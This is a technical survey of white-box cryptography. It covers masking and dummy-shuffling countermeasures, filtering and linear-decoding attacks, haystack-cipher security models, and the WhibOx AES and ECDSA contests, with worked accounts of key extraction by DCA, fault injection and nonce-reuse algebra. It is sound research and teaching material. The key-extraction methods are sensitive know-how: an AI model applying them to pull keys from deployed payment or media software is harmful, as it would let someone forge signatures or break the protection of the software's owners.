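Shuffling only the real operations gives little protection in software. The exclusive-or of all 16 results is the same in any order. The attacker can run the program on two inputs that differ only in their first byte, x₁ and x₁′, and combine the two traces by exclusive-or. In the sum over all the S-boxes, the other 15 contributions cancel, which leaves

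S(x₁ ⊕ k₁) ⊕ S(x₁′ ⊕ k₁)

This depends on one key byte, so the attacker can try all 256 values and use linear decoding as before.

Biryukov and Udovenko therefore add dummy computations. The program contains s copies of the circuit, called *slots*. One slot processes the real input and the others process random data. The input determines which slot is real, and the program keeps only that slot's output. A sum over all slots now includes random values, so the attacker cannot predict it.

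The program must also refresh the slots after every AND gate by adding random bits to the dummy slots and a zero to the real one. Biryukov and Udovenko proved that, with this refresh, s slots resist decoding with products of up to s − 1 values. They were the first to prove a defence for any degree the designer chooses.

The limit is exact, because an attack using products of s values works. The attacker multiplies the same intermediate bit from all s slots. The product is always 0 when the real bit is 0, whatever the dummy slots contain, but it is sometimes 1 when the real bit is 1. An attacker can look for this pattern by choosing inputs for which a key guess predicts a 0, then adding a few for which it predicts a 1.

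Dummy shuffling also has fairly low overhead. With two slots, each XOR gate becomes two gates, each AND gate becomes eight, and the program needs one random bit per AND gate. This gives the same degree of protection as the much larger 2018 gadgets.

Like the 2018 scheme, it needs additional protection against DCA. With three slots, a given slot is the real one in a third of the runs, and in half of the other runs it contains the right bit by chance. The bit in that slot therefore matches the real value in two thirds of the runs, which gives a correlation of 1/3. Biryukov and Udovenko again suggested combining their method with linear masking.

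### One formula against both attacks

In the same year, Seker, Eisenbarth and Liśkiewicz put the two kinds of protection into a single masking scheme:

x = x₁ ⊕ … ⊕ xₙ ⊕ y₁·y₂·…·y_d

The n linear shares protect against correlation attacks, and the product of d further shares protects against linear algebra. The attacker has to combine n recorded values for a higher-order correlation attack, or use products of d values for higher-degree decoding. Both attacks become exponentially harder as the designer raises n and d. The scheme has much less overhead than adding linear masking to the 2018 scheme, but its designers provided gadgets only for products of two or three shares.

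Charlès and Udovenko (2023) pointed out in *LPN-based Attacks in the White-box Setting* that raising d also makes one kind of attack easier. With d = 5, the product of five random bits is 1 in only one run in 32 on average. In the other 31, the linear shares alone add up to x, so the attacker faces a linear system with about 3% errors, and learning parity with noise is easier when errors are rare. The complexity of their attack includes a factor of (1/(1 − 2⁻ᵈ))ᵐ for a window of m values. With 50 values, this factor is about 1.8 million for d = 2 but only about 5 for d = 5. The attack is still exponential in the size of the window.

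The following year they found an attack that did. Charlès and Udovenko (2024), in *White-box filtering attacks breaking SEL masking*, remove the product by discarding some of the runs. Here is a small example with two linear shares and a product of two:

| Run | x₁ | x₂ | y₁ | y₂ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
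| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The sum x₁ ⊕ x₂ is wrong in runs 2 and 5, so linear decoding fails on the full set. If the attacker keeps only the runs where y₁ is 0 (1, 3, 6 and 7), the product is always 0, so the sum is always right.

The attacker does not know which recorded value is y₁, but can try each one in the window. A longer product makes this easier, since the whole product is 0 whenever any of its factors is 0. The attacker keeps only the runs in which the chosen value is 0, which is about half of them, and so needs about twice as many runs as for linear decoding. The work grows by a factor of m, to about m^3.8 steps, and depends on neither n nor d. A designer could try to prevent this by storing the factors in inverted form, but the attacker can repeat the attack,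 keeping the runs in which the chosen value is 1.

Charlès and Udovenko tested the attack on AES programs with five linear shares and a product of two or three. It recovered the full key in about two hours with windows of 50 values, and in about five hours with windows of 400. With a product of two, filtering took about 0.03 seconds per window of 50 values, compared with 6.5 seconds for higher-degree decoding. The software that produced the traces left out some operations, especially for products of three. Complete traces would be longer, so the attack would be slower, but the time per window would stay the same.

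None of this contradicts the security proof of Seker and colleagues, because the proof's model of an algebraic attack does not include an attacker who selects runs by an intermediate value.

### Combining shares and slots

Charlès and Udovenko write in *S5* that filtering had left designers with no viable countermeasure. They therefore examined the combination that the dummy-shuffling paper had only suggested, and found that its security depends on the order of the two steps.

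If the designer applies linear masking first, dummy shuffling then copies the whole masked circuit into s slots. The random bits that refresh the slots are a weak point, because the real slot always receives a 0. With three slots, the attacker keeps only the runs in which the refreshing bits for the first two slots are both 1, so the real slot must be the third. About one run in twelve qualifies. Shuffling has no effect in these runs, so linear decoding finds the shares.

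If the designer applies dummy shuffling before linear masking, the masking also splits the refreshing bits into shares. The attacker would then have to filter on many more values at once, which is impractical. Charlès and Udovenko recommend this order in all circumstances.

The table compares the schemes by the approximate work that the best known attack on each takes for a window of m values. It leaves out the factor for the number of key guesses.

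| Protection | How a secret bit x is stored | Best known attack | Steps per window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear masking, 2003 | x₁ ⊕ … ⊕ xₙ | Linear decoding | m^2.8 |
| Non-linear masking, 2018 | x₁ ⊕ x₂·x₃ | DCA | m |
| Dummy shuffling, 2021 | One real slot among s | DCA | m |
| Combined masking, 2021 | x₁ ⊕ … ⊕ xₙ ⊕ y₁·…·y_d | Filtering, then linear decoding | m^3.8 |
| Linear masking, then dummy shuffling | n shares in each of s slots | Filtering on s − 1 values | m^(s+1.8) |
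| Dummy shuffling, then linear masking | n shares for each of s slots | Higher-order DCA or higher-degree decoding | mⁿ or m^(2.8s), whichever is less |

The designer can raise the exponent only in the last two rows, and the programs become very large. An unprotected AES circuit has about 31,000 gates. It grows to 1.7 million with three slots and then three shares, and to 15.5 million with seven of each.

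Charlès and Udovenko propose a cheaper scheme, which they call S5, for semi-shuffled secret sharing scheme. It uses ordinary linear masking for all the shares except the last, which it stores in s slots:

x = x₁ ⊕ … ⊕ xₙ₋₁ ⊕ (the last share, read from the real slot)

The program therefore no longer needs a complete masked copy of the circuit for every slot. By their analysis, S5 resists the main automated attacks that work from traces alone. They did not consider faults or an attacker who studies the program's structure.

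### Haystack ciphers

Each of these schemes came with an argument that it resisted the attacks known at the time, but attackers often succeeded with methods the argument didn't cover. With their haystack ciphers, Charlès and Udovenko tried to define what a value-hiding method should achieve against any attack on a window. They treated the method as an encryption scheme, because cryptographers already have good definitions of security for encryption.

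To encrypt a bit, a haystack cipher encodes it as shares, adds a number of unrelated random bits, and puts everything in a secret order that stays the same every time. The shares are the needle and the random bits are the hay. The secret order is the key of this cipher, and anyone who knows it can pick out the shares and decode the bit. Each part has a counterpart in an attack on a white-box program:

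| Haystack cipher | Attack on a white-box program |
|---|---|
| Plaintext | Value of the selection function |
| Ciphertext | Values recorded in one window during one run |
| Secret order | Positions of the shares in the window |
| Request to decrypt an altered ciphertext | Fault |
| Failed decryption | Fault that the program detects |
| Forged ciphertext that decrypts successfully | Fault that the program does not detect |

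The standard test for encryption is a game in which the attacker may ask for the encryption of any messages, then submits two messages of their choice and receives the encryption of one of them. The scheme has *chosen-plaintext security* if no efficient attacker can identify which message was encrypted noticeably more often than by guessing. For a haystack cipher, this corresponds to resisting trace attacks. An attacker who guesses a key byte can choose inputs that make the selection function 0 or 1, and should not be able to see any difference between the two cases in the window.

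Linear masking fails this test. With n shares and r bits of hay, an attacker who obtains slightly more than n + r encryptions can find the shares by solving linear equations, as in linear decoding. Filtering breaks the scheme of Seker and colleagues in the same way, and correlation alone breaks dummy shuffling.

In the tougher *chosen-ciphertext security* game, the attacker may also alter ciphertexts and ask for their decryption, which corresponds to injecting faults and observing their effect. This attacker is stronger than a real one, who has to work out from the cipher's output what happened to the hidden bit. In the strictest version of the game, the attacker wins by producing any new valid ciphertext, even if they learn nothing from it.

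An attacker can use faults to distinguish the shares from unrelated values. In the model, linear masking requires only one attempt per position, because every flip of a share changes the secret bit. Dummy shuffling raises this to about s attempts, because a flip matters only if it hits the real slot. For a share inside a product, the number of attempts roughly doubles with each additional factor. A designer can therefore slow the attacker down but can't rely on hiding the shares among unrelated values.

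The model also implies a minimum size for a secure encoding. If there are too few ways to encode a bit, the attacker can collect encodings until some of them repeat. If too many altered encodings are valid, the attacker can find one by trial and error. To make both attacks take about 2¹²⁸ attempts in the strictest game, an encoding must be at least 384 bits longer than the value it hides. An encoding of that length could still be insecure.

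In April 2026, Charlès and Udovenko added a proof for dummy shuffling followed by linear masking. They still describe a secure haystack cipher as a goal that no countermeasure clearly meets, and faults remain the greater obstacle.

In later work, *On the Fault Injection Security of White-box Ciphers*, Alam, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026) studied three other ciphers, SPACE, Galaxy and WEM, which use key-dependent tables. Their attacker can corrupt a limited number of table entries to make encrypted messages easier to decrypt. An attacker who chose which entries to corrupt, up to a quarter of them, could recover a message from some versions of SPACE and Galaxy with probability 1/256, while WEM remained highly secure. Alam and colleagues also propose a software check that detects such changes with high probability. But they assume that the attacker does not change the program's instructions,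 and a white-box attacker could try to remove the check.

### What a secure encoding would not protect

A secure haystack cipher would not by itself make a program secure. The model covers the encoded values but not the calculations inside the gadgets, and those calculations can leak a secret even if every stored value is safe. The model also assumes truly random bits, whereas a white-box program has to derive its randomness from its input. Charlès and Udovenko say that how to do this securely is an open problem.

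The model also leaves out structure hiding, which it can do only by limiting the attacker to a small window. An attacker with the complete recordings, even in scrambled order and without the program, could look for three positions a, b and c where c = a·b in every run. These would probably be the inputs and output of an AND gate. By repeating this for other gates, the attacker could reconstruct the circuit. Biryukov and Udovenko had already concluded in 2018 that nobody can formally separate value hiding from structure hiding.

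Real attackers can use the structure to choose better windows. *Higher-Order DCA Attacks on White-Box Implementations with Masking and Shuffling Countermeasures* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) describes an automatic analysis of how values depend on one another, which can pick out small groups likely to contain all the shares. A designer who uses five linear shares may rely on the attacker having to search about 8 trillion sets of five in a window of 1,000 values. If the analysis narrows the search to 50 related values, only about 2 million sets remain.

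## The public AES contests of 2017 and 2019

In the first two WhibOx contests, held in 2017 and 2019, designers could combine any defences they liked and keep them secret, and anyone could try to extract the keys. This was closer to the commercial situation than the tests in research papers, which usually cover one defence at a time and assume the attacker knows which defence it is.

### Rules and scoring

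ECRYPT-CSA, a European research consortium, ran the first contest from 15 May to 24 September 2017 alongside that year's CHES conference. ECRYPT-CSA's *CHES 2017 Capture the Flag Challenge* sets out the rules. A designer chose an AES-128 key, hid it in a C program, and uploaded the source code to a public server. Anyone could download the code immediately and try to find the key. Designers and attackers could remain anonymous and did not have to explain their methods. Designers had until 31 August to post programs, and attackers then had another 24 days.

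According to the results presentation by ECRYPT-CSA (2017), the source code could take up to 50 megabytes and the compiled program up to 20 megabytes. The program could use up to 20 megabytes of memory and one second per run. Wang (2020), one of the attackers, points out in *On the Practical Security of White-Box Cryptography* that these limits were generous. The tables of the 2002 design by Chow and colleagues would fit into 20 megabytes about 25 times over. At one second per 16-byte block, a program would need more than 17 hours to encrypt a megabyte.

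A program earned points while it remained unbroken. After n days it had n(n + 1)/2 points, so 12 days were worth 78 points and 28 days 406. An attacker who submitted the correct key received as many points as the program had then. After the first break, the program's score fell back to zero as gradually as it had risen, so later attackers could still earn points. Only a designer's best program and an attacker's best break counted towards the final ranking.

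These rules gave an attacker who found a key early a reason to delay submitting it, at the risk that somebody else would submit it first. A program's official survival time may therefore be longer than the attack took.

### The 2017 results

Designers posted 94 programs, and attackers extracted the key from every one. Goubin, Paillier and colleagues (2018), in *How to Reveal the Secrets of an Obscure White-Box Implementation*, count 877 separate breaks, or about nine per program. About 86% of the programs lasted less than a day. The strong entries came late: until 20 August, no program had earned more than one point. These five lasted longest:

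| Designer | Days unbroken | Points | Total breaks | First to break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biryukov and Udovenko | 28 | 406 | 1 | Goubin, Paillier, Rivain and Wang |
| Marin | 12 | 78 | 1 | Biryukov and Udovenko |
| Riou | 11 | 66 | 3 | Biryukov and Udovenko |
| Anonymous ("chaes") | 10 | 55 | 2 | Anonymous ("You!") |
| Carmer, Lepoint, Malozemoff and Raykova | 8 | 36 | 2 | Biryukov and Udovenko |

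The fifth program used a weakened form of indistinguishability obfuscation, a theoretical method for disguising any program.

Most of the 877 breaks were of easy targets. Attackers broke one program 39 times, and a single team broke 89 of the 94 programs. The team that won the attackers' prize broke only one program, the one with the most points. Biryukov and Udovenko, who won the designers' prize, were also the first to break three of the other four programs in the table. The survival times of the best entries depended heavily on which programs a few specialists chose to attack.

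Two of the winning attackers, Paillier and Rivain, belonged to the organising committee, and their company, CryptoExperts, had written the software for the contest server. When the organisers announced the results, they addressed the obvious suspicion by pointing out that CryptoExperts had not hosted the server, which was at Eindhoven University of Technology, and that the software was open to inspection.

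Most attackers did not publish their methods, so the results alone do not show how much skill the breaks required. To find out, Alpírez Bock and Treff attacked the programs again in *Security Assessment of White-Box Design Submissions of the CHES 2017 CTF Challenge*. They started with DCA and used fault analysis (DFA) when DCA failed. If neither worked automatically, they tried small changes to the program or the attack.

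| Successful attack | Manual work | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| DCA | None | 50 |
| DCA | Simple changes, such as removing dummy operations | 5 |
| DFA | None | 14 |
| DFA | Removing repeated computations or finding the right place for the fault | 7 |
| Second-order DCA, which combines pairs of recorded values | None | 1 |

Fully automatic attacks therefore broke 65 of the 94 programs, or 69%, but 37 of those 65 were ordinary AES programs with no white-box protection. Of the other 57 programs, automatic attacks broke 28, or about half, and 13 lasted at least a day in the contest. These figures measure the designers' efforts more fairly than the 86% of all 94 programs that failed on the first day.

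The automatic attacks did much worse against the strongest entries. In an earlier report on the same project, *Security assessment of WhibOx 2017 candidates*, Treff (2019) had broken only one of the 13 programs that lasted a day. The automatic attacks were also not always the fastest. Second-order DCA took about 16 hours to break a program that somebody had broken within 78 minutes during the contest.

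Some programs resisted DCA by performing huge numbers of useless operations, which made the traces too long to process. Treff considers this useful in a contest but undesirable in a real product. The 2017 rules encouraged it, because a program that took a second to run earned points at the same rate as one that took a millisecond.

### Opening the 2017 winner

The contest server named Biryukov and Udovenko's program Adoring Poitras. Goubin, Paillier, Rivain and Wang first tried DCA and DFA on it, but neither worked because the program split most of its secret bits into too many shares for a search and had some protection against faults. They therefore had to find out how the program was built.

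The source code was about 28 megabytes and contained 1,020 functions with meaningless names. Some compilers needed more than 30 hours to process it. The attackers found that the program used only 210 of the functions, which were copies of 20 different ones. They removed the rest and gave the remaining functions and variables readable names. Wang reports that they did most of this by hand.

The cleaned code was a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own instruction set. The cipher was a 15-megabyte string of instructions for this machine, so a person could read all the C code without finding any sign of AES. Each instruction contained the number of inputs, the function to use, and the inputs. Once the attackers understood this format, they could imitate the virtual machine and translate the whole string back into ordinary C.

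The result was a sequence of more than 2,500 loops, nearly all performing simple operations on bits. About a thousand of the loops only swapped values in memory, which seemed to have no effect on the output. The attackers deleted these loops and compared the outputs before and after on many random inputs. This test doesn't prove that the two versions always agree, but extracting the key doesn't require a proof.

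They next noticed that bits in different positions never affected one another until near the end. They guessed that the program was running 64 × 64 = 4,096 separate AES computations side by side, most of them with false keys. To find the real ones, they left out one computation at a time when the program combined the results. In three cases, the combined result became zero for every input they tried. This happened because the program contained three identical copies of the real computation and combined them by exclusive-or. The exclusive-or of three equal values is that same value, but if one is left out, the other two cancel to zero.

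The attackers kept one of the real computations and discarded the other 4,095. This left a circuit of about 600,000 single-bit gates, roughly 19 times as many as unprotected AES needs.

The attackers shrank the circuit by running it on many random inputs and looking for gates it did not need. Some gates always gave the same value, and others always gave the same output as another gate. A third group produced random-looking bits that the attackers could flip without changing the final output. They replaced these bits with zeros and simplified whatever depended on them. After several passes, 280,000 gates remained. A computer can do this work, but people first had to turn the program into a circuit.

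The attackers still did not know where in the circuit the first round took place. They drew a graph with a point for each intermediate value and arrows from each value to those computed from it. The first 20% of the circuit looked like a tangle. When they plotted only the first 5%, they saw a dense ball with 16 branches, which joined in four groups of four. This matches the first round of AES, where 16 S-boxes feed into MixColumns four at a time.

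A standard clustering algorithm separated the branches, but the attackers had to adjust by hand which part of the graph it processed. Most of the branches they used contained between 439 and 568 values, and the largest contained 615. Only 29 to 59 values from each branch affected later parts of the circuit. If a branch was an S-box, those values had to contain its output in encoded form.

The attackers then applied linear decoding analysis to the outgoing values of each branch. They needed no more than 100 traces, and each set of equations took a few microseconds to solve. They recovered 14 of the 16 key bytes this way and found the last two by trying all 65,536 possibilities, which was quicker than adjusting the clusters again.

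The attack took about 200 hours of work over three weeks. Wang estimates that reverse engineering took a third of the time, and that shrinking the circuit and studying its dependencies took another third. The attackers spent the rest looking for a suitable attack and carrying it out, including trying some ideas that failed. Solving the equations took almost no time. Most of the work went into finding a few dozen relevant values among the many millions the program computed, so the layers that hid the structure protected the key for much longer than the masking did.

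Wang expected that the team could break another program from the same generator, with a new key and new random data, in a few hours, or faster with better tools.

### The 2019 contest

The second contest ran from 18 March to 21 August 2019. The organisers, CryptoExperts and Cybercrypt, kept the size limits but changed the scoring to reward efficient programs. They also measured survival to the minute and offered bonus points for decrypting a message without the key. According to the results presentation by WhibOx (2019), a program that had survived for t days had α·t² points, where α depended on its performance. The performance score was

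α = log₂(2 / (time × size × memory))

with each quantity measured as a fraction of its limit. A program that used everything the rules allowed had a score of 1. Halving its running time, size or memory use added 1 to the score, so it earned points twice as fast.

The 2019 contest attracted 63 participants and 27 programs, far fewer than in 2017, but several programs lasted longer. Three programs, all by Biryukov and Udovenko, were still unbroken when the contest closed. They also won the attackers' prize by breaking the runner-up's program. The bonus for decryption made little difference, because nobody decrypted a message from any program before an attacker had extracted its key.

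The winning program encrypted a block in about 0.05 seconds and used less than half the permitted size and memory, which gave it a performance score of 7.73. Its final total of 3,308 points corresponds to just under 21 days of survival. Biryukov and Udovenko posted it shortly before the deadline, within two hours of another surviving program, and posted the third survivor only three days earlier. Attackers therefore had about three weeks to break these programs before the contest ended. The 2017 winner had also taken about three weeks to break, so surviving until the end was not strong evidence of a more secure design.

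Attackers broke all three programs soon after the close. Alpírez Bock and Treff give total survival times of 51, 50 and 30 days, so one was broken within about ten days of the close and the other two after about a month.

### Breaking the three survivors

*Defeating State-of-the-Art White-Box Countermeasures with Advanced Gray-Box Attacks* (Goubin, Rivain and Wang, 2020) explains how to extract the keys from all three programs. The programs combined linear and non-linear masking, and also used decoy computations, virtual machines and misleading source code. Two of them, for example, contained long strings of valid C code that did nothing and that the compiler removed.

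The attackers again began by cleaning up the code and translating the virtual machine's instructions, but they describe this stage as lightweight. The first program they attacked, number 100, used a virtual machine with only three types of instruction. They did not have to reconstruct the whole design because they had found a more automatic way to locate the shares.

The method exploits the AND gadgets of a masked program, which multiply every share of one secret bit x by every share of another bit y. With three shares each, x₁ appears in AND gates with y₁, y₂ and y₃. An attacker who lists all the values that the program multiplies by x₁ therefore has every share of y and can XOR them to recover y.

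The attacker does not need to know that x₁ is a share, because a program can make such a list for every value in the circuit, combine the entries by exclusive-or, and add the results to the trace. Ordinary DCA can then search the extended trace. The number of combinations grows only with the size of the circuit, so the attacker avoids the huge search that makes higher-order DCA impractical.

With non-linear masking, the sum no longer equals y exactly, but it usually remains correlated with y. Goubin and colleagues calculate correlations of 1/4 or 1/2 for two natural ways of combining linear and non-linear masking. A third way resists the basic attack, so they extend the attack to follow the dependencies one step further. The extended attack finds a weaker correlation, which halves with each additional linear share.

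Program 100 also used a form of dummy shuffling, with 256 copies of the circuit. An attacker who always recorded the same copy would need about 65,000 times as many traces. But the attackers found a gate where flipping a bit changed the final output only if the bit belonged to the real copy. They used this test to choose which copy to record for each input.

With 767 traces of the first 18% of the circuit, they recovered seven key bytes. Trying smaller groups from each list gave eight more, and they found the last byte by testing all its values. They also showed that searching for the real copy was unnecessary. Adding the values from all 256 copies weakened the signal, but 15,000 traces were enough to find the key.

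The other two programs, numbers 111 and 115, were so similar that the same attack worked on both. At first it produced peaks for many keys, apparently because the programs contained computations with false keys in the early rounds. The attackers therefore targeted the last round and worked backwards from the correct output, which fits only the real key. They recovered the complete last-round key of both programs, and with it the AES key. Their example for number 115 used 5,000 traces.

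### How to interpret survival times

The longest survival time rose from 28 days in 2017 to 51 days in 2019, even though the winning program also had to be efficient to earn its points. This suggests that designers had improved, as Goubin and colleagues also believe. But about 30 of the 51 days came after the contest ended, when breaking the program no longer earned points, and nobody recorded how many people were still trying.

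A survival time measures calendar days, which can represent very different amounts of work. The four attackers spent 200 hours on the 2017 winner, an average of 50 hours each. If they had divided the work evenly and done nothing else, they might have finished in less than two weeks. A program with a weaker design could survive much longer if nobody found it interesting.

Contestants also competed for points and a place on a public scoreboard, whereas someone who extracts a key from a film or payment app may be able to make money from it, so a criminal group might work for far more than 200 hours. But contestants received the C source code of a program that did nothing but AES. An attacker on a commercial app usually has only the compiled machine code and has to find the cipher inside a much larger program. The contest results could therefore overestimate or underestimate how long a commercial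 product would withstand attack.

Keeping a design secret delays the first break much more than later ones. Attackers in both contests had to learn each design from scratch, and the survival times include the time this took. A company that uses one generator to produce programs for many customers, or changes only the key every month, would get the full benefit of secrecy only once. Alpírez Bock and Treff therefore recommend replacing a program before anyone is likely to break it, and using a different design each time.

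Treff describes the industry's working definition of "secure" as unbroken for a certain number of days, with only manual attacks succeeding. By that standard, a few days or weeks can be enough. He and Alpírez Bock thought that Marin's program, which came second in 2017, offered the most interesting balance of speed, size and security for practical use, even though it lasted less than half as long as the winner. No later WhibOx contest has tested newer AES designs in the same way, since the 2021 and 2024 editions were about digital signatures.

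## The public signature contests of 2021 and 2024

WhibOx replaced AES with the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA) for its third and fourth contests. Companies want protected ECDSA programs for tasks such as signing contracts on a phone or approving cryptocurrency payments. Attackers extracted the key from every entry in both contests. The longest-lasting entry survived 35 hours in 2021 and almost five days in 2024, compared with 51 days for the best AES program of 2019.

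### How ECDSA signs a message

A digital signature proves that the holder of a private key, a secret number d, approved a message. The signer publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check signatures. Whoever extracts d can sign anything in the owner's name.

ECDSA works with remainders after division by a large public prime n. It also uses the points of an elliptic curve, which have their own rule for addition. Adding k copies of a fixed public point G gives another point, kG. Computing kG from k is easy, but finding k from kG is infeasible if the numbers are large enough. The private key is a number d, and the public key is the point dG. Both contests used the standard curve P-256, for which n is 256 bits long.

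The signer first reduces the message to a 256-bit fingerprint, the hash h, and then takes three steps:

1. Choose a secret number k, called the nonce, for this signature only.
2. Compute kG and let r be its horizontal coordinate, modulo n.
3. Compute s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n, where k⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k.

The signature is the pair (r, s). In a toy version with n = 23, let d = 7, k = 5 and h = 10, and suppose the curve gives r = 3. Then k⁻¹ is 14, because 5 × 14 = 70, which is 1 mod 23. The sum h + r·d is 31, which is 8 mod 23, so s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) is 14 × 8 = 112, which is 20 mod 23.

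Rearranging the formula for s gives

s·k − r·d = h (mod n)

An attacker who has the message and its signature knows s, r and h but not k or d, and one equation cannot determine both. More signatures don't help, because each adds a new nonce along with a new equation, so there is always one more unknown than there are equations.

Reusing a nonce gives the attacker the second equation needed to find the key. Suppose the toy program signs a second message, with hash 12, and uses the nonce 5 again. The new signature is (3, 2). Since r depends only on the nonce, the attacker can detect the reuse by comparing the signatures. Subtracting the second signature's equation from the first gives 18k = −2, so k = 5 modulo 23. Substituting this into the first equation gives 3d = 90, so d = 7 modulo 23. Sony made this mistake when it signed PlayStation 3 software with a constant nonce.

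### Nonces in a program the attacker controls

An ordinary signing program gets a random nonce from its operating system. A white-box attacker can make the operating system return the same nonce every time, have the program sign two different messages, and calculate the key from the signatures. A white-box program therefore has to compute the nonce from the message hash, as the 2021 rules required. *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* (Barbu, Beullens and colleagues, 2022) adds that these nonces must look exactly like random numbers to anyone who does not know the function that generates them.

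Some designers tried to get randomness anyway. *Attacks Against White-Box ECDSA and Discussion of Countermeasures* (Bauer, Drexler and colleagues, 2022) reports 29 entries that read the computer's clock and six that used the contents of uninitialised memory. Replacing the clock with a constant neutralised the first kind, and running the programs in an emulator neutralised the second.

Computing the nonce from the message opens the way to a fault attack. A program that signs the same message twice now uses the same nonce twice, so the attacker can run it once normally and once with an error. In the toy example, suppose an error in the calculation of kG changes r from 3 to 4. The program uses the wrong r in the formula for s and also prints it as part of the signature. The sum h + r·d becomes 38, which leaves 15, and 14 × 15 = 210 leaves 3. The attacker now has two equations with the same two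 unknowns:

20k − 3d = 10

3k − 4d = 10

Subtracting the second from the first gives 17k + d = 0, so d = −17k, or 6k modulo 23. The second equation then becomes 2k = 10, so k = 5 and d = 7.

The attacker doesn't need to control the error, because the program outputs the faulty r. Almost any error in calculating kG works if the nonce stays the same, and this calculation is most of the program's computation. Faults in AES, by contrast, have to fall in the right round, and the attacker usually needs several.

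### The 2021 results

Designers submitted 97 programs between 17 May and 22 August 2021. Each program could use up to 20 megabytes of storage, 20 megabytes of memory and three seconds per signature. Attackers submitted 898 correct keys. Barbu and colleagues give the longest survival time as 35 hours, while Bauer and colleagues give 33. Survival times were so short that luck affected the ranking. The server published each entry as soon as it passed the tests, so a designer could gain several hours by posting a program when most attackers were asleep.

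The two papers come from the leading attackers. Barbu's co-authors include a team from the French security company IDEMIA, which broke 92 entries during the contest, more than anyone else. Bauer and colleagues were the winning attackers, from the German company Giesecke+Devrient, and the runners-up, from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). Both groups wanted automated attacks because reading 97 obfuscated programs would have taken too long.

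The IDEMIA team reports these success rates:

| Attack | All 97 entries | 67 strongest entries |
|---|---|---|
| Logging calls to the arithmetic library | 32% | 1% |
| Finding repeated nonces | 60% | 49% |
| Exploiting biased nonces | 72% | 61% |
| Injecting faults | 75% | 69% |

The second column leaves out 30 programs that handled the nonce k or the private key d without any disguise. Logging worked mainly on these programs. The contest allowed programs to use GMP, a public library for arithmetic on large numbers. The team replaced GMP with a version that recorded every number it received, then searched the record for d, k and values such as r·d.

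To find repeated nonces, the team signed all 32,896 hashes with exactly one or two bits set to 1 and looked for matching values of r. It broke well over half the entries this way without examining their code.

A *biased* nonce is one that the attacker can partly predict. If every nonce starts with six zero bits, the attacker can compute what k would be for any guess at d, and a wrong guess produces six leading zeros only once in 64 signatures. About 43 signatures are therefore enough to single out the right 256-bit key. There are too many keys to test individually, but these conditions are linear in d, and a method called lattice reduction can find the solution directly. The team tested signatures of the hashes 0 to 999 for several kinds of bias. One kind arose when the designer saved time by multiplying a small random number by a large constant.

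Bauer and colleagues tested a different set of attacks and gave the totals in a conference talk. The table shows their two most successful fault attacks and three attacks that exploit weak nonces:

| Attack | Entries broken |
|---|---|
| Fault in r, with the faulty value in the output | 88 |
| Fault that gives two messages the same nonce | 75 |
| Related nonces within one program | 49 |
| The same nonces in different programs | 40 |
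| Repeated nonces within one program | 33 |

The two groups' figures differ because they searched differently. Bauer and colleagues checked for repeated nonces only when the nonce was constant or when the hashes were 0 and 1, so they found fewer. To inject faults, they replaced each program's instructions, one after another, with instructions that do nothing.

Related nonces are a subtler weakness than repeated ones. Suppose a program computes each nonce by adding a number that depends only on the first half of the hash to one that depends only on the second half. Changing the second half from one value to another then shifts the nonce by the same amount t, whatever the first half is. An attacker who signs four suitable hashes gets signatures with the nonces k₁, k₁ + t, k₃ and k₃ + t. These signatures give four equations in the four unknowns d, k₁, k₃ and t.

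An attacker can also recover the keys of two programs that have different keys but the same nonce function. Signing the same two messages with both programs gives four equations in four unknowns, the two nonces and the two private keys. Bauer and colleagues found six groups of entries that shared a nonce function. Many of the designers had apparently started from the organisers' sample program, which used the same nonce for the hashes 0 and 1. A company that sells one design to several customers could make the same mistake.

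Only nine entries withstood the fault in r, and related nonces broke all nine, so two automatic attacks together broke every entry. Ledger's *Black-box attacks on white-box ECDSA* (2022) describes an even cruder tool that changes random parts of a compiled program. It broke 84 of the 97 entries in minutes, without the attackers looking at the source code or the compiled program.

Hiding the intermediate values did not prevent fault attacks. One contestant, who used the name Sir Kwit, submitted eight programs that ran as long sequences of simple operations on 32-bit words. Bauer and colleagues extracted one of these sequences, which had 2,127,669 steps, but could not find the key by studying its values. Fault attacks recovered the keys from all eight programs.

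### The winning design of 2021

A team called zerokey, from KU Leuven and Eindhoven University of Technology, submitted the two entries with the most points. The team, which included Ranea, adapted the implicit functions he had helped develop for the cipher Speck, so the program solves disguised equations instead of evaluating formulas.

The program contains 256 pairs of precomputed curve points. Each bit of the hash selects one point from a pair, and the sum of the selected points is kG. The nonce is the sum of the numbers that belong to those points. Adding two points P and Q normally involves a division, which would turn into a polynomial of very high degree. But two equations of degree three describe the sum R just as well:

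(Pₓ + Qₓ + Rₓ)(Qₓ − Pₓ)² = (Q_y − P_y)²

(R_y + P_y)(Qₓ − Pₓ) = (Q_y − P_y)(Pₓ − Rₓ)

Here x and y are the coordinates of each point. Once the program fills in P and Q, both equations are linear in the coordinates of R and easy to solve. The designers mixed the point, the nonce and the hash together with secret affine maps, so the equations no longer show which variable is which. They did the same to the final formula, s·k = h + r·d.

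The weak spot is the step between the two parts. Curve coordinates are computed modulo a prime p, but s is computed modulo a different prime, n. A value that has wrapped around at p comes out wrong modulo n, so the program tries corrections until the resulting signature passes the standard check. To keep the number of tries small, the designers had to use very small coefficients, such as 0, 1 and 2, in the last secret map. Barbu and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who knows the design can find this map by trying the possibilities.

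The contest rewarded efficiency as well as survival, so the team posted two versions:

| | Challenge 227 | Challenge 226 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per signature | 0.04 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
| Program size | 4.42 MB | 15.44 MB |
| Survival | 33 hours | 35 hours |
| Points | 20.39 | 11.19 |

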